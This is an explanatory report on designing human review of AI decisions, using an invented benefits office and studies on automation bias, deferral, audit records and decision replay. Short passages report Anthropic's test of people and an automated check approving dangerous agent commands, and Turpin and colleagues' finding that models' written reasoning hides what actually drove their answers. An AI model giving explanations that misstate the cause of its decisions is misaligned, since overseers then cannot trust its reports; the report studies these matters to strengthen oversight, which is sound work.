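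It also needs the right answers for some high-confidence cases, and a threshold never provides them. This is the best reason to select some outputs at random, even though random review corrects few errors. If the invented office samples 200 high-confidence outputs, about 4 will be wrong. The officers will find about 3 of those and also wrongly override about 4 of the 196 correct ones. Anyone who counts all 7 overrides as system errors will estimate an error rate of 3.5% instead of 2%, so a second officer should settle each override before it enters the statistics. (Random checks can also take place after decisions take effect, which a later section covers.)

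### Handing over where the person does better

A confidence threshold is based only on how likely the system is to be wrong. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, also accounts for how likely the person is to be wrong, and hands a case over when the person would do better by enough to justify consulting them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule, which assigns each case to the decider with the lowest total of expected loss from errors and consultation fee.

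Two invented applications show the difference, again with 200 euros per error and 10 per review.

| Invented case | Chance the system is wrong | Chance the officer is wrong | Expected cost, system decides | Expected cost, officer decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A courier with irregular self-employed income | 40% | 38% | 80 euros | 86 euros |
| An employee whose payslip includes a one-off holiday payment | 8% | 1% | 16 euros | 12 euros |

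A threshold at 9.7% would send the courier to an officer, who would do hardly any better than the system, and would leave the employee to the system. Learned deferral does the reverse. (In the courier's case it would be better still to ask for more documents. Montreuil and colleagues develop this idea, with a model that also chooses which extra information to obtain for the person who decides, if the expected reduction in errors is worth the fee.)

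The office's break-even formula is a simple version of the same comparison. After a check, the chance that the result is wrong is p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × f, and the check helps if this is lower than p. The formula uses one d and one f for all cases, while learned deferral lets them vary from case to case.

To learn that variation, the office needs to know how its officers perform on many kinds of cases. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard training queries every expert on every example, which defeats the purpose of using experts sparingly. Its method queries at most one expert per example, and in the paper's experiments it matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries. The method still requires the correct answer to every training example, which a benefits office rarely has. Learning from live cases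 while deferring some of them raises other problems, which are better discussed with retraining.

Zhan (2026), in *MPD²-Router*, adds practical limits in a model that routes eye images in glaucoma screening. The model treats a missed case of glaucoma as worse than a false alarm, accounts for which of 12 experts are available for each image, and keeps the share of images deferred to them within a budget. Zhan reports that it substantially lowered clinical cost compared with the AI alone. But only one of the three image collections contains ophthalmologists' own diagnoses, so the result depends partly on substitute labels. If no expert is available, the AI decides. An office should think carefully about this default, because in a benefits office it would mean automatic refusals whenever the officers were busy.

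Most of this research assumes that people perform equally well whatever mix of cases they receive. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. The researchers first tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, with the rarer class making up 3.21% of the training images. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all images to a person, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare-class images.

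They then had 226 people classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Some participants received equal numbers of each, and others received 90% of one kind. People who saw mostly smooth galaxies classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% in the balanced group. Likewise, people who saw mostly galaxies that were not smooth classified fewer of those correctly. The researchers suspect that people who keep giving the same answer start to feel that a different one is due, though their data don't settle this. The participants were untrained paid volunteers who weren't told what mix to expect, so trained caseworkers may react differently. But the office shouldn't assume that its officers' detection rate on a random sample will hold for a pile of difficult refusals. The figure of 323 for the invented office depends on that assumption.

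### Leaving room in the queue

The office's 2,000 low-confidence outputs amount to 100 a day, and its officers can check 110. It seems wasteful to leave ten checks a day unused. But queueing theory has a standard formula for a single queue in which both the arrivals and the time each case takes vary at random:

mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

At 100 cases a day, the average case spends 0.1 working days waiting and being checked. At 109 cases a day, only 180 more a month, it spends a full day, which is ten times as long. At 110 there is no stable average, because the queue keeps growing.

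Backlogs build up because officers can't save unused hours from a quiet Monday for a busy Tuesday. An office with plenty of slack catches up quickly, but one running at 99% of its capacity may take weeks. For simplicity, the formula treats the whole team as one fast officer. It also ignores predictable rushes, such as the end of the month, which would make the waits longer.

The ten spare checks should therefore go to a random sample of decisions that have already gone out, rather than to more cases waiting for release. Officers can do these checks in quiet hours and postpone them when the queue is full.

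A fixed confidence threshold makes the length of the queue hard to control, because the number of cases below it changes whenever the applicants, the model or the instructions change. If the invented office's threshold were as unstable as the one in Yorke's experiment, the officers could get anything from 90 to 4,100 cases a month. The office could instead rank each day's outputs by risk and check the top 100, which keeps the queue short, but on a day with 150 risky cases, 50 would go out unchecked. That may be acceptable for grants, but a refusal that the law requires a person to check has to wait for an officer, so the office needs enough officers for the busy days.

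### Testing the review as part of the system

All these choices affect one another, so Chatrath and colleagues evaluate the system and its reviewers together. If c is the share of cases the system decides alone, a its accuracy on those cases, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up right, then

overall reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

In the invented office, c is 80% and a is 98%. Of the 2,000 reviewed outputs, 163 are still wrong or have become wrong, so h is 91.8%. Overall reliability is 96.8%, which corresponds to the 323 remaining errors.

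Chatrath and colleagues used the formula to calculate what share of the clinical questions a person would have to review for each agent to reach 76% reliability. The agents using GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. The GPT-5.4 agent needed review in 39.2% of cases and the Sonnet 5 agent in 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A hospital that compared only their accuracy could therefore choose the one that gives its doctors a third more review work. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and a person would have to review all of its answers to reach the target.

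The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A threshold passed only if its reliability in the test stayed above the target after allowing for chance. Among thresholds that just met the target on the first half, only 46% passed. When the researchers aimed five percentage points above the target on the first half, 95% passed. An office that tunes its threshold on last month's cases should expect similar failures on new cases and leave some margin.

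No clinician reviewed cases for this study, however. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed reviewers would get 90% of the cases right. They calculate that reviewers would need to be at least 67.7% accurate for Sonnet 5 to meet the target, and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, and agents that are less accurate than that even on their most confident cases, no threshold can bring the combined accuracy above 90%.

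### A trial with real reviewers

The evidence from breast cancer screening is much better, because researchers have tested a selection rule on real patients and followed them for two years. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place within Sweden's national screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the final results.

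The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the usual practice. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*.

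Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and that they detected 29% more cancers than in the control group, without a higher rate of false positives. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers rather than the number of cancers detected, because some tumours would never have harmed the woman. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They include the errors that matter most for a selection rule, which are the cancers in mammograms that looked safe enough for one reader.

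The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, according to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93. The researchers designed the trial to test whether screening with AI was no worse than double reading by more than a set margin, and it met that standard. That test can't establish the claim in AusDoc's headline that AI cuts interval cancers by 12%. Screening with AI also found a larger share of the cancers present, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*.

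MASAI is good evidence that a risk score can direct a second reader to the cases that need one. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the score, because the radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the images, and no group received only one of the two. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, including those with the lowest scores, whereas the invented office releases 8,000 decisions a month that no officer has read.

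## Setting up review so that errors are caught

The example assumes that officers in the invented office correct 70% of the wrong outputs they see. Reviewers in experiments often do much worse. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestion was right for all of the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

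Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The lower figures are in effect detection rates, because a radiologist who rates an image correctly despite a wrong suggestion has corrected an error. Even the best group's rate is far below the office's 70%.

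Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of studies on doctors who use AI, warns against applying these numbers to ordinary practice. The experiment's AI was simulated, no patient depended on the ratings, and systems in clinical use are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. The objection about error rates is weaker for an office that sends its officers only doubtful cases. In the invented office, the AI is wrong in 22% of those cases, fairly close to the experiment's 30%.

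### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions and disregard information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI systems that audit code, summarises the older research on people and distinguishes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

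Dratsch's radiologists made errors of commission, but errors of omission can also be serious, as a study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham shows. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. False alarms did not have this effect. On the 14 healthy cases where the tool marked something, readers were right more often with it than without it (39% against 21%). The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose many cases that the tool got wrong, but the result still matters for the design of review screens. If the invented office's software highlights doubtful entries on a payslip but not the holiday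 payment, an officer may check that payment less carefully than if the software highlighted nothing.

Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. But the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were misled quite often, so an organisation can't rely on seniority alone.

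It isn't clear that people defer more to machines than to other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice from either an "AI" or a "human expert", and it harmed their accuracy about equally. But in an experiment that Sele and Chugunova describe in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, people were less willing to adjust a recommendation from an algorithm than a nearly identical one from other people. If the first result is right, hiding that an output came from an AI won't help much, and wrong advice from a colleague can mislead a reviewer just as wrong advice from an AI can.

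Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones because reviewers get used to confirming when nearly every output is right. In the galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues, people were less accurate when one answer dominated. The EDPS cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that it is ironic to automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine's work. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver, who was supposed to be monitoring the car, was watching a television show on her phone.

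The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The effect of effort is one reason to expect the office's detection rate to fall if its officers have to read all 10,000 files. Opening a third payslip takes extra effort, and an officer with seven minutes per file will often skip it.

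Reviewers sometimes lack the information they need to notice an error. Sele and Chugunova gave 292 students at ETH Zurich short personal profiles and asked them to predict how well the people described had done in a maths test. The students also received a recommendation from a statistical model or from other people. Those who could adjust the recommendation made the predictions less accurate overall. They also adjusted large errors less often than small ones, and by smaller amounts. They couldn't check the answers, so they could hardly have known which errors were large. Similarly, an officer who sees an income of 1,750 euros without the payslips can hardly tell whether the figure is wrong.

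A reviewer may also see the error and let it stand. According to the EDPS, the managers in Polish job centres who discouraged or prohibited overrides feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Advisers had no clear guidelines on when to override, and the way the system displayed its results made them hard to judge. The EDPS adds that people hesitate to override a system that may turn out to be right. An officer who overrides a correct refusal is solely responsible for the mistake, while one who confirms a wrong refusal can say she followed the system.

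The EU's Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, studied a different conflict, between fairness and company interests, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. According to the EDPS, some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system that was not, and some received none. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had told them what those interests were. More time or a better screen would not necessarily lead such reviewers to correct a biased output, since they may not see that as their job.

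### People who approve an AI agent's commands

Programmers who use AI agents face many of these problems at once. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, changes files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and in manual mode it asks for permission first. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure proves little by itself because most of the commands are probably harmless.

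Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which an outside firm hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

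An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught just 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, barely more than the check alone. Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were also working in an environment built for the study, where a mistake could not damage their own code. But even if programmers caught three times as many dangerous commands when working on their own code, they would miss more than half. The 89% covers dangerous commands only, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the check would block. Anthropic still recommends that a person review what Claude does when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

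The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Many of those rejections are probably changes of mind rather than corrections. But a programmer usually has an opinion about how to approach a task, and may have none about the sixtieth command that needs approval. It seems sensible to ask for approval at the points where the person already has a view.

New users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%, according to an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, they went from acting as a gate to acting as a switch. Whether they catch more errors this way is unknown, because an interruption may only mean that the user wanted something else.

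### What helps, and how well anyone has tested it

Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the output. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which people who had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation relied on it less. This takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the task and then compare. The invented office could use a quicker version, in which the officer works out the monthly income from the payslips and enters it before the screen shows the system's figure and label. An officer who enters 1,400 and then sees 1,750 has a reason to look for the cause of the difference. This wouldn't reveal every error, but the officer wouldn't have to recalculate most of the file.

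Explanations of an AI's output don't reliably help reviewers catch its errors. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. The clinicians chose less accurately when the recommendation was wrong and came with a brief, easy-to-understand explanation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

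Designers can use that condition. Suppose the system in the invented office explains the warehouse worker's refusal with "average income exceeds the limit by 150 euros". This is true and sounds precise, but it gives the officer nothing to check. If the screen instead shows that 1,750 is the average of 1,400, 1,400 and 2,450, with a link to each payslip, the officer will probably wonder about the last number and find the holiday payment.

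A trial with a fairly recent model gives some support to warnings about particular outputs. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from the ratings of three other language models. The second group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

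The physicians got the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The researchers also inserted the errors by hand. Other models may well detect such errors, but they are less likely to detect errors they would make themselves. In Yorke's experiment, a traffic light based on agreement would have been green for all 191 labels that only the human coders disputed.

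*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which training alone didn't prevent AI errors from worsening physicians' diagnostic reasoning. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those offered recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. As Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped without being enough.

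Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Sánchez describes a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland who began using AI to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before they began using it and in 22.4% in the three months after. The drop may have another cause, such as a change in the mix of patients. An office could guard against the risk with little extra work by having officers decide a few cases a week from the documents alone.

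None of these trials compared time limits, so the best amount of time per case is still a guess. Anthropic's figures suggest that session length matters as well as the minutes per item, so it may help to split a day's reviews into shorter blocks. The annotation experiment suggests another inexpensive change. An office that requires a written justification for overriding a refusal could also ask for a short reason for confirming one, because the careful choice takes more work if officers can confirm with one click.

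The evidence for protecting people who override comes from cases like Poland's rather than from trials. A rule against punishing overrides would help, though managers can discourage overrides in other ways. It would probably help more to count the wrong outputs an officer confirms as well as the correct ones she changes, so that an officer who confirms everything no longer looks faultless.

Using a second reader is an old way to catch errors, and how much it helps depends on who can override. The table assumes that two officers in the invented office independently check each of the 2,000 low-confidence outputs.

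| Invented arrangement | Detection rate | Wrong-override rate | Errors left among the 2,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One officer | 70% | 2% | 163 |
| Two officers, and either can override | 91% | 4% | 101 |
| Two officers, and both must agree to override | 49% | 0.04% | 225 |

Requiring a second signature for an override works worse here than having one officer. Letting either of two officers override works better, but it doubles the work. If the office has enough staff for only 2,000 checks, reading 2,000 files once is better than reading 1,000 files twice, because it removes a net 277 errors rather than 169. The MASAI trial, which reserved second readings for the riskiest mammograms, is consistent with this.

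The 91% depends on the officers' mistakes being unrelated. But both may miss the same holiday payment, and a second officer who sees the first one's decision may simply defer to it. The second officer should therefore give her own answer before seeing the first one's.

### Measuring whether review works

Many organisations watch the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. The invented office should expect 17%, because its officers change 339 of the 2,000 low-confidence outputs. If the rate dropped to 1%, something would almost certainly be wrong. But a 17% rate doesn't show that review works, because an officer who changed 17% of outputs at random would have the same rate.

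| Invented reviewer | Overrides | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs made wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The office's officers | 339 | 308 | 31 |
| Someone overriding at random | 340 | 75 | 265 |

The random reviewer catches only 17% of the errors and leaves the office with more errors than if nobody had reviewed anything. A second officer who reread some of the overrides would soon notice the problem, because only 22% of the random reviewer's overrides are right, compared with 91% of the real officers'. To find the errors that the officers missed, somebody also has to reread outputs they confirmed. Of the 1,661 confirmed outputs, 132 are wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain about 16 missed errors. A second officer with the same detection rate would find about 11 of them, or fewer if she tends to miss the same kinds of errors as the first.

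To test review with planted errors, the office gives officers cases with known mistakes and counts how many they correct. If they correct 70 of 100, the 95% interval for their detection rate is about 60% to 78%. That is precise enough to tell a working review from a nominal one, but much too rough to rank individual officers, because the interval for an officer who catches 7 of 10 is about 40% to 89%.

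The wrong-override rate needs its own test, with files that someone has confirmed to be right. If officers wrongly change 2 of 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%. At 7%, the break-even error rate would be 9% rather than the 2.8% in the office's calculation, and many of its reviews would do more harm than good. People do reject good advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. (The trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little.)

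Organisations disagree about where to plant errors. Spain's AESIA confines the practice to test environments, while airports do it during real screening, with a technique called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener learns soon afterwards that the image was artificial.

AESIA's limit protects people from a planted error becoming a real decision. A false image of a gun delays a traveller by a few seconds, but a planted refusal that was issued by mistake could leave a tenant unable to pay her rent. However, officers who know they are being tested in a test environment may read more carefully than usual, and the office would then overestimate their detection rate. Planting errors in live work measures how officers perform under normal conditions, and where real errors are rare it may also help to keep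 them alert.

The invented office could compromise by putting fictitious applicants into the live queue and never altering a real person's file. The software would have to remove these applications before any letter or payment went out, and officers should know that some applications are fictitious, but not which ones. The office can plant only the mistakes it has thought of. If the system counts holiday payments as wages and nobody has discovered this, nobody will plant that error, and officers may score well while missing it every day.

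### Green's objection

Some critics doubt that better review is the right goal. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for such oversight. He argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what these policies ask, and that the policies make matters worse by letting governments adopt faulty or controversial algorithms on the grounds that a person will be watching. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame a low-level official.

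Sele and Chugunova found that students who had to hand the decision over completely preferred the algorithm to an equally accurate human source 66% of the time. When students could adjust the recommendation, that preference rose by 7 percentage points and they felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the results worse.

Green wants institutions to do the work that policies now leave to individual reviewers. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why any algorithm is suitable and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency could not use it, even with a human reviewer. The agency would then have to publish its justification and wait for democratic review and approval.

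One reply, which the EDPS gives, is that oversight fails because organisations set it up badly. The EDPS draws on Sterz and colleagues (2024), who name four necessary conditions for effective oversight. The invented office illustrates each condition, and each is paired with an example of what happens without it.

| Condition | In the invented office | Where it was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reviewer has the means to intervene and override | An officer can change the label before the letter goes out | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system that pushed the plane's nose down |
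| The reviewer has the relevant information | The payslips appear beside the calculated income | Sele and Chugunova's students had only short profiles |
| The reviewer has agency, so she can really override when appropriate | No manager forbids or punishes overrides | Some Polish job centres prohibited them |
| The reviewer's intentions fit the role | The officer wants the right result for the applicant | The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study favoured their company's interests |

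These conditions explain many failures, but not the ones in the mammography experiment. Dratsch's radiologists could choose any rating, had the images in front of them and had no apparent reason to want a wrong answer, yet they gave a wrong rating to most of the images with wrong suggestions. An organisation can meet all four conditions and still have reviewers who miss most errors, so it must also measure the detection rate.

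Another reply is that people and AI do well together in some settings, such as breast screening in MASAI. Green wrote before those results, but they are only a partial answer to him. They show that AI can help a radiologist find cancers, not that a radiologist can catch the AI's mistakes. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most where it marks a spot that the doctor can quickly inspect. Checking a benefits case is sometimes like that and sometimes more like working through the whole claim again.

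Green's proposal also has drawbacks. While an agency waits for approval, its staff keep deciding cases by hand, and Green cites evidence that algorithms can be more accurate and consistent than public servants. Evidence gathered before adoption also goes out of date as staff and caseloads change. His demand for proof is still reasonable, and it doesn't require abandoning human review. The invented office could try the system on a few hundred closed cases before buying it, publish how many errors its officers caught, and repeat the test every few months. It would also need to decide in advance how low the detection rate may fall before it stops using the system.

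## Recording a decision so that it can be retraced

A school cleaner complains to the invented benefits office that it refused her rent support in April, although she earns 1,200 euros a month and the limit is 1,600. To find out what happened, the office needs a decision record, the stored data from which someone can reconstruct a past decision. Retracing the decision means working back from its output, through the processing steps, to the inputs. The office can do this only with data it saved at the time or can still get elsewhere.

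### What the record has to hold

| What to store | In the cleaner's case (invented) | If the office didn't store it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original input and its source | The March payslip, which she uploaded herself | She can probably send another copy, but nobody can prove that the system received the same one |
| The transformed input | Pay of 1,200 euros, pay period "weekly", monthly income 5,200 euros | The office can recompute it if the old software still runs |
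| Versions of the models, prompts and settings | Document reader 4.2 | Installation logs may show them, but a provider may have withdrawn the old model |
| The output and its score | "Not eligible", 97% | A new run may give a different result |
| The rule or threshold | Income limit of 1,600 euros | The office can usually look it up, if it dates its rules |
| What the reviewer saw | A screen with the income and the limit, and a link to the payslip | Lost |
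| The action proposed and the action taken | The system proposed a refusal and the office refused | The refusal letter survives, but the proposal may not |
| Who acted, when and why | Officer 14 approved it on 10 April because the income was above the limit | Other logs may show the time, but the reason is lost |

A record of a decision can easily omit what the reviewer saw. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who approves a small code change after all the tests pass. The record may not show whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions behind the change. If the benefits office stores only officer 14's approval, nobody can tell later whether she ignored the payslip or was never shown it. The office would need to retrain her in the first case and redesign the screen in the second.

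AESIA advises storing the proposed action as well as the final one. Otherwise, an officer's correction could overwrite the system's label, and the office would lose its evidence that the system made a mistake. The reason for a decision should also refer to a particular rule. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends storing the exact policy clauses that produced a decision, so that policy writers can trace a disputed case to the clause responsible.

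Retracing a decision requires a record of the settings as well as the program code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tried to retrace how the social network X chooses posts, using the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X has published. They started with the finished timeline and followed each decision back to its source. At 13 points they could go no further because the code relied on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. For example, the code lowers the ranking of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by multiplying their score by 0.75, but that is only the default, and X may use another value. They also found old code that the current system never runs, which could mislead an auditor who assumed that all the published code was in use.

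AI agents need longer records because they take many steps before reaching a result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, tool use, outputs, outcomes, reasoning and rejected plans. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the logs consistent across organisations.

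An organisation also has to decide when to write the record. If the office's software sends a refusal and then crashes before saving anything, the decision has no record. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's action until the record of the decision permitting it is in the log. The software can only add to this log, and each entry contains a hash of the one before, which is a short code calculated from that entry's data. If anybody alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, which reveals the tampering. The researchers tried this on a lending workflow with a real language model, running it with and without these controls on the same recorded model outputs. They say the method controls what is recorded, not what the model decides, so an agent can still make a bad loan even when the record is complete.

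### Four ways to examine a past decision

With a good record, the office can reconstruct the decision, replay it, or change one input and see whether the result changes. It can also ask a model to explain the decision afterwards, but that explanation is much weaker evidence.

To reconstruct a decision, someone reads the stored data and puts the events in order, without having to run any software. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) point out in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* that a process can be traceable even if nobody can repeat it exactly. The record has to show how the result came about and why a person or system accepted it.

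The office replays the decision by running the same inputs through the same versions again. A matching result suggests that the record contains everything that mattered, but it doesn't show that the decision was right. In the cleaner's case, a replay would calculate an income of 5,200 euros and refuse her again. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, observes that many logs hold enough data to replay a decision but too little to judge it, for instance because nobody recorded whether the system had the right data. The record contains what the system received, so somebody has to compare that with an independent source to find out whether it was true.

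The office learns more by changing one input and keeping everything else the same. If changing the pay period from "weekly" to "monthly" turns the refusal into a grant, the pay period made the difference. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, used the same method on AI agents. Six language models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from fixed search results, and Hagar changed only what the agent remembered about the user. Over 3,000 trials, a memory that the user preferred a certain publisher made the agent 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to cite that publisher among its first three sources. With live search results, Hagar could not have told whether the memory or the search engine caused the change.

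When asked why it made a decision, a model generates a new, plausible answer from the text it now has, without access to the calculation that produced the original result. If the office gave a language model the cleaner's file, which shows an income of 5,200 and a limit of 1,600, the model would answer that she earns too much. Nothing in the file would lead it to mention the document reader.

Reasoning that a model writes while making a decision can be misleading too. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows why a model's explanation is not evidence of what caused its decision. An auditor can still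 use the explanation to get ideas about the cause, then test them by changing the inputs.

### Why a replay may give a different answer

Older software usually gives the same result for the same input, but language models often don't. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) cites a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. The model gave 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words) and then began to diverge.

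The differences arose because the server processes requests in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it slightly affects the arithmetic. A tiny difference can change one word, and every later word depends on that one. When the company used software whose arithmetic didn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same. Even then, a different graphics chip or software version can change the result, so an exact replay needs the original setup.

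Many organisations rent a model from a provider and don't control that setup. Hagar warns that a model's name may not always refer to the same underlying model. If an organisation reruns an April decision in June under the same model name, it may therefore be testing a different system.

Outside data changes as well. Suppose the benefits office's system looked up the cleaner's address in a population register in April and she moved in May. A replay in June would use her new address unless the office had saved the address it retrieved in April. If an AI agent can send letters or make payments, the office has to block those actions during a replay, or the cleaner will receive a second refusal letter.

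Replay can still be useful. Mandl and colleagues suggest comparing only the properties that matter for the next step in the process. The office could compare the income, the label and the reason for a refusal, and ignore differences in wording. It should also run the case several times. If a language model refuses the same application in 17 of 20 runs, the result was partly due to chance, and the applicant would probably want to know that.

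### Tracing the payslip fault

The office starts with the cleaner's record. Her stored payslip covers 1 to 31 March and shows pay of 1,200 euros. The next field, filled in by the document reader, gives the pay period as "weekly". The software then converted 1,200 euros a week into a monthly income:

1,200 × 52 / 12 = 5,200 euros.

This is about 4.3 times what she earns. Every step after the reader worked as intended, since 5,200 is above the limit and the rule for such incomes is to refuse.

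According to the version log, the office installed version 4.2 of the reader on 3 March. Before then, the reader recorded "monthly" for payslips with the same layout as the cleaner's. The update is therefore a likely cause, but the payroll company could have changed its payslips in the same week. To check, the office runs the cleaner's payslip through versions 4.1 and 4.2 on a test computer. Version 4.1 reads "monthly" and version 4.2 reads "weekly", because the new version mistakes the heading "weekly hours" for the pay period.

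Next, the office looks for other people with the same problem. It checks every decision since 3 March with a pay period of "weekly" against the stored payslip, because many of these people really are paid every week. In 120 of the decisions, the payslip covers a whole month.

The office then reruns these 120 cases with the correct pay period and the rules that applied on the day of each decision. If it used today's rules, it would mix the effects of the fault with those of any later changes. In the rerun, 40 refusals become grants and the other 80 results stay the same. Most of those 80 applicants earn more than 1,600 euros even when the software reads their payslips correctly. The rest earn less than about 370 euros a month, so their income stayed below the limit even after the software had multiplied it by 4.3.

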